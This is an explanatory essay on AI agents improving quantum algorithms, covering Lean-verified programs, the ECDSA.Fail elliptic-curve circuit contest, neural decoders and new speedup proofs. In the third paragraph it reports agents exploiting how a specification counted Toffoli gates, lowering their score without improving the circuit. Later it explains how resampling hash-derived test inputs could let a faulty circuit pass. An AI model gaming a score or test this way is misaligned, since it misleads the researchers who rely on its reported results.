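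1. Researchers write a specification in Lean. It states what the program must do and how to count its cost, and leaves blanks for the program and the proofs.
2. Teams of Gemini 4 agents design a program, prove that it meets the specification, and prove what it costs.
3. A separate checker, which the agents cannot alter, confirms that they have proved the original theorem from Lean's standard axioms and that the stated cost is correct.

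The proofs work backwards from the desired result. Suppose a program applies one Hadamard gate, and a measurement should then give 0. Working back through the gate turns this requirement into a score for how closely the starting state matches (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The state |0⟩ scores ½, which is the probability that the program gives the desired result. With two Hadamard gates, the score is for how closely the starting state matches |0⟩, so |0⟩ scores 1. Similar rules cover measurements, branches and loops. A proof can therefore cover a program with thousands of qubits without anyone listing its amplitudes.

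People still have to check that the specification describes the right task. In one case, agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates to lower their score without improving the circuit, and the specification had to be rewritten. In *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), which used AI agents to prove nine quantum algorithms, people likewise review the problem and the list of permitted operations, and Lean checks everything else.

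### What the agents improved

For most tasks, cost means the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, counting each Toffoli gate as four T gates. For search, it means the average number of rounds of parallel queries.

| Task | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine, a common arithmetic routine | 290-fold |
| Simulating how a fusion plasma slows down a fast particle | 11.8-fold |
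| Simulating a molecule that reacts to light | 8.2-fold |
| Finding energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.5-fold |
| Finding all the marked items with parallel searches | Up to 2.57-fold |
| Finding any one marked item with parallel searches | Up to 1.22-fold |

The light-sensitive molecule has 187 electrons and 47 atomic nuclei, and storing their positions takes 5,616 qubits. One of the agents' improvements reduces the number of gates needed to simulate the pull of each nucleus on the electrons. The earlier design prepared a superposition with unequal weights for different nuclei. But a carbon nucleus has six units of charge, so it attracts an electron exactly as six single charges at the same point would. The agents' program therefore prepares an equal superposition and assigns six branches to each carbon nucleus and one to each hydrogen nucleus.

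For the enzyme, the program must repeatedly select one term of the Hamiltonian and look up its angles. The earlier design stored the term's number in binary and used it to read a table. The agents' program gives each term its own qubit and sets only the chosen one to 1, so that Clifford gates, which use few resources, can supply the angles. Human researchers had already tried this and found it slightly worse because it needs more qubits, but they had suggested mixing the two methods, and the agents got that mixture to work.

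Several teams worked on each problem. They shared verified programs and notes on failed ideas through a wiki, and every four hours they held a "conference" to discuss unproven ideas. On average, ideas from other teams accounted for 39 percent of the reduction in resources needed for the three scientific simulations. The largest single improvement to the simulation of the light-sensitive molecule cut the resources needed by 34 percent. One team proposed the idea at a conference, and another refined and proved it.

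The gains in search are small because the √N limit leaves little room for improvement. When several processors search for any one of several marked items, published methods needed 94 to 99.7 percent as many rounds as a standard benchmark based on Grover's algorithm. The agents' programs need 82 percent, which people had already achieved with a single processor, and the number of rounds still grows as √N.

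All three scientific simulations remain too large for the first fault-tolerant machines. IBM's planned Starling would have about 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, a product of about 2 × 10¹⁰. The enzyme program needs a product of 4.4 × 10¹¹, and the light-sensitive molecule needs 6 × 10¹⁴ to simulate one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Shirobokov and colleagues attribute some of this size to their own specifications, one of which required the program to be correct even for starting states that cannot occur in nature.

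### Shrinking the circuits that attack elliptic curves

AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, was an important forerunner of this work. It rearranges a given circuit to use fewer T gates. A T gate turns an amplitude by 45 degrees if a qubit is 1. Combined with some Clifford gates, which take fewer resources, it can do so if a chosen group of qubits contains an odd number of 1s. Much of a circuit then reduces to a list of such groups, one for each T gate, and many different lists have the same effect apart from Clifford gates. For example, if a group appears twice, the two turns add up to 90 degrees, so Clifford gates can replace both T gates.

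AlphaTensor-Quantum treats the search for the shortest list as a game. The list determines a three-dimensional table of bits, each move removes one group's contribution, and the aim is to turn every bit to zero in as few moves as possible. A neural network learned to play by trial and error. It matched the best hand-made designs for many circuits, and for one kind of multiplication it found a method similar to one Anatoly Karatsuba discovered around 1960.

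ECDSA.Fail is a public contest that the company Eigen Labs launched in May 2026. Contestants use general-purpose AI agents, instead of a specially trained network, to design circuits for adding points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve, the step that dominates Shor's attack on it. The score is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred people and their agents cut the score by 86 percent in about eight weeks, from 2,715 qubits and 3.96 million gates to 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. Later entries reduced it further.

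The winning product is less than half that of the circuit Google kept secret, but the comparison is not quite fair because the contest supplies one of the two points as ordinary data, while an efficient version of Shor's algorithm has to select it in superposition. Long and colleagues built a circuit that selects the point in superposition using 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, which is still fewer qubits and gates than Google's circuit uses.

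Unlike the DeepMind programs, these circuits are tested rather than proved correct. Each must give correct results on 9,024 inputs, which a hash function derives from the circuit itself. A contestant can change the hash, and therefore the inputs, by adding operations that do nothing, and can repeat this until the circuit passes. A circuit that fails on 0.19 percent of inputs, the rate Long and colleagues measured for their version, would pass about once in 30 million attempts, which is feasible for a computer. Hiding a 1 percent failure rate would take more than 2¹²⁸ attempts. Testing is reasonable here because Shor's algorithm can tolerate rare failures, but it would be risky for a program whose answer nobody could check.

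The contest also gives some evidence about originality. The most important design idea, recording the steps of Euclid's algorithm and replaying them, came from a paper by Tanuj Khattar and colleagues. No agent in the contest applied it to elliptic curves until André Schrottenloher published a detailed way to do so in early June. The agents then improved that method very quickly. This shows that fast optimization doesn't always come with good invention, but it doesn't show that the agents could not have made the connection, because few people had joined the contest by early June.

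Other researchers have already built on the results. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, used a contest circuit to split an attack into 102 shorter runs. Shorter runs help because a machine has to keep its qubits free of errors only until each run ends. The largest run is 3.87 times smaller than in an earlier one-run design, but the total work is almost nine times larger. They also proved that, within their budget and for runs planned in advance, splitting alone could have made the largest run at most 1.86 times smaller. The rest of the gain had to come from better circuits.

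### Decoders that learn from errors

The standard decoder for the surface code uses matching, which pairs up the parity checks that detected an error and looks for the most likely set of errors connecting them. It works well if the assumed error rates are right and errors are independent.

A standard decoder can choose the wrong correction if it assumes that qubits flip independently. Suppose five qubits in a line are protected against flips by four checks, each comparing two neighbours, and only the check between the second and third qubits finds a mismatch. Either the first two qubits flipped or the last three did. If each qubit flips independently 1 percent of the time, the first explanation has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and the second about 1 in a million, so the decoder chooses the first. But if a fault in the chip flips the last three qubits together once in a thousand rounds,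 the second explanation is about ten times as likely as the first.

A learned decoder can discover such a fault from data. AlphaQubit, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, is a neural network that updates its internal record after every round of checks, then estimates the probability that the logical qubit has flipped. Its training examples need to include only the check results and whether the logical qubit ended up wrong, not the individual errors. Google DeepMind trained it first on simulations and then on a smaller amount of data from a real chip. It made fewer mistakes than matching did on Google's hardware, but it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine.

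Speed has been the main difficulty since then. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) observes that most neural decoders are designed for accuracy, with little regard for the microsecond deadlines of superconducting chips. The standard methods have also improved. *Latency-Constrained Hardware-Aware Quantum Error Correction Co-Design with Adaptive Confidence-Gated Neural Decoding* (2026) notes that PyMatching 2, a newer matching program, is roughly a hundred times faster than earlier ones with no loss of accuracy. Union-find, another standard method, gives up a little accuracy for speed.

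Some learned decoders now run in real time. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026), researchers in China used a neural network on a programmable chip to correct a distance-3 surface code while the quantum processor was running. The network did about as well as a decoder working on the same kind of data afterwards. Distance 3 is very small, though, and a useful machine would have to decode hundreds of much larger patches at once. *Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time* (2026) covers real-time decoding for a different type of machine, which computes by joint measurements on small entangled states.

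Even a perfect decoder cannot recover information that the code's checks never collected. If a better decoder raised the surface code's threshold from 0.75 to 0.825 percent, the logical error rate at distance 23 would fall to about a third of its previous value. That is useful, but increasing the distance to 25 would reduce the error rate more.

### Sorting the results

AI has also found quantum algorithms that, unlike the savings described so far, change how fast the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. They include Anthropic's algorithm for module lattices and the main algorithm in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*.

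A third example is *Quantum Algorithms for OPI Variants Beyond Locality and Classical Decodability* (Ragavan and Shutty, 2026), which studies linear equations in which every unknown must be nonzero and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime. With remainders after division by 3, x + y + z = 0 allows (1, 1, 1) but not (1, 2, 0), which contains a zero. An AI system that was supposed to prove that classical computers could match a quantum method's speed found new quantum algorithms instead. It then found a classical algorithm for a narrower set of cases.

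The quantum algorithm needs the entry-by-entry products of two rows of coefficients to stay within a fairly small family of lists, and the classical algorithm needs the same for products of three rows. Equations that meet only the quantum algorithm's condition are candidates for a quantum advantage, though a better classical algorithm might still solve them.

AI systems have also proved limits on classical algorithms. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) study the polynomial gap between quantum and classical algorithms that remained after Tang's work on recommendation systems. The number of queries depends on a quantity ρ, whose square is roughly the number of equally strong patterns in the table of coefficients. The quantum algorithm needs about ρ queries and the best classical one about ρ⁴. GPT-6.1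 Sol found a proof that, in the worst case, no classical algorithm can do much better. If ρ is 100, the quantum algorithm needs about a hundred queries and the classical one up to a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This theorem rules out any future classical algorithm that would erase the quantum speedup, but it also shows that the speedup cannot grow much, because no quantum algorithm can use substantially fewer than ρ queries. The theorem doesn't count the work of building the quantum memory. The researchers say the model's first proofs were hard even for experts to follow, and they spent much of their effort rewriting them.

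| Kind of result | Examples from AI systems |
|---|---|
| Constant-factor savings | The programs of Shirobokov and colleagues, the ECDSA.Fail circuits, AlphaTensor-Quantum, learned decoders |
| Quantum algorithms with slower growth | Module lattices, the vector dihedral problem, the equations of Ragavan and Shutty |
| Proofs that limit speedups | PSI's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, the fourth-power limit of Chakrabarti and colleagues, the hardness of beating Goemans and Williamson's guarantee for Max-Cut |

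### Whether more intelligence widens the quantum advantage

The module-lattice algorithm is the best evidence that people had missed important speedups. Experts had studied quantum attacks on related lattices for more than a decade, partly because the security of new standards depended on those lattices. But this algorithm and the other new ones in the table all exploit algebraic symmetry in some way. They are evidence that more speedups exist, but not that interference will help with problems that lack this kind of structure.

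The long list of constant-factor savings is much weaker evidence about what remains to be found. Researchers gave the agents a fixed task and a number to reduce, rather than asking them to find a new problem on which quantum computers excel. AI also progresses fastest where a computer can score each attempt, which is not yet possible for quantum methods that work well in practice but have no proof.

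Better classical algorithms, by contrast, can make a quantum computer unnecessary. The running time of the new 3-SAT algorithms grows more slowly than that of any quantum algorithm previously known for the problem, and Claude's attack on HAWK needed no quantum computer. No theorem rules out a classical algorithm that would do the same for factoring.

Elliptic curves may show both effects. AI agents have greatly reduced the resources needed for the quantum attack, but if Valsorda is right about the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December, AI has also found a classical attack on the same kind of curve. A superintelligence would probably make more discoveries of both kinds. The classical ones seem likely to matter more in planning, ordinary machine learning and many ground-state calculations, where the quantum advantage is already small or doubtful, while the quantum ones would matter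 more for simulating how quantum systems change over time, where the case for a quantum advantage is much stronger.
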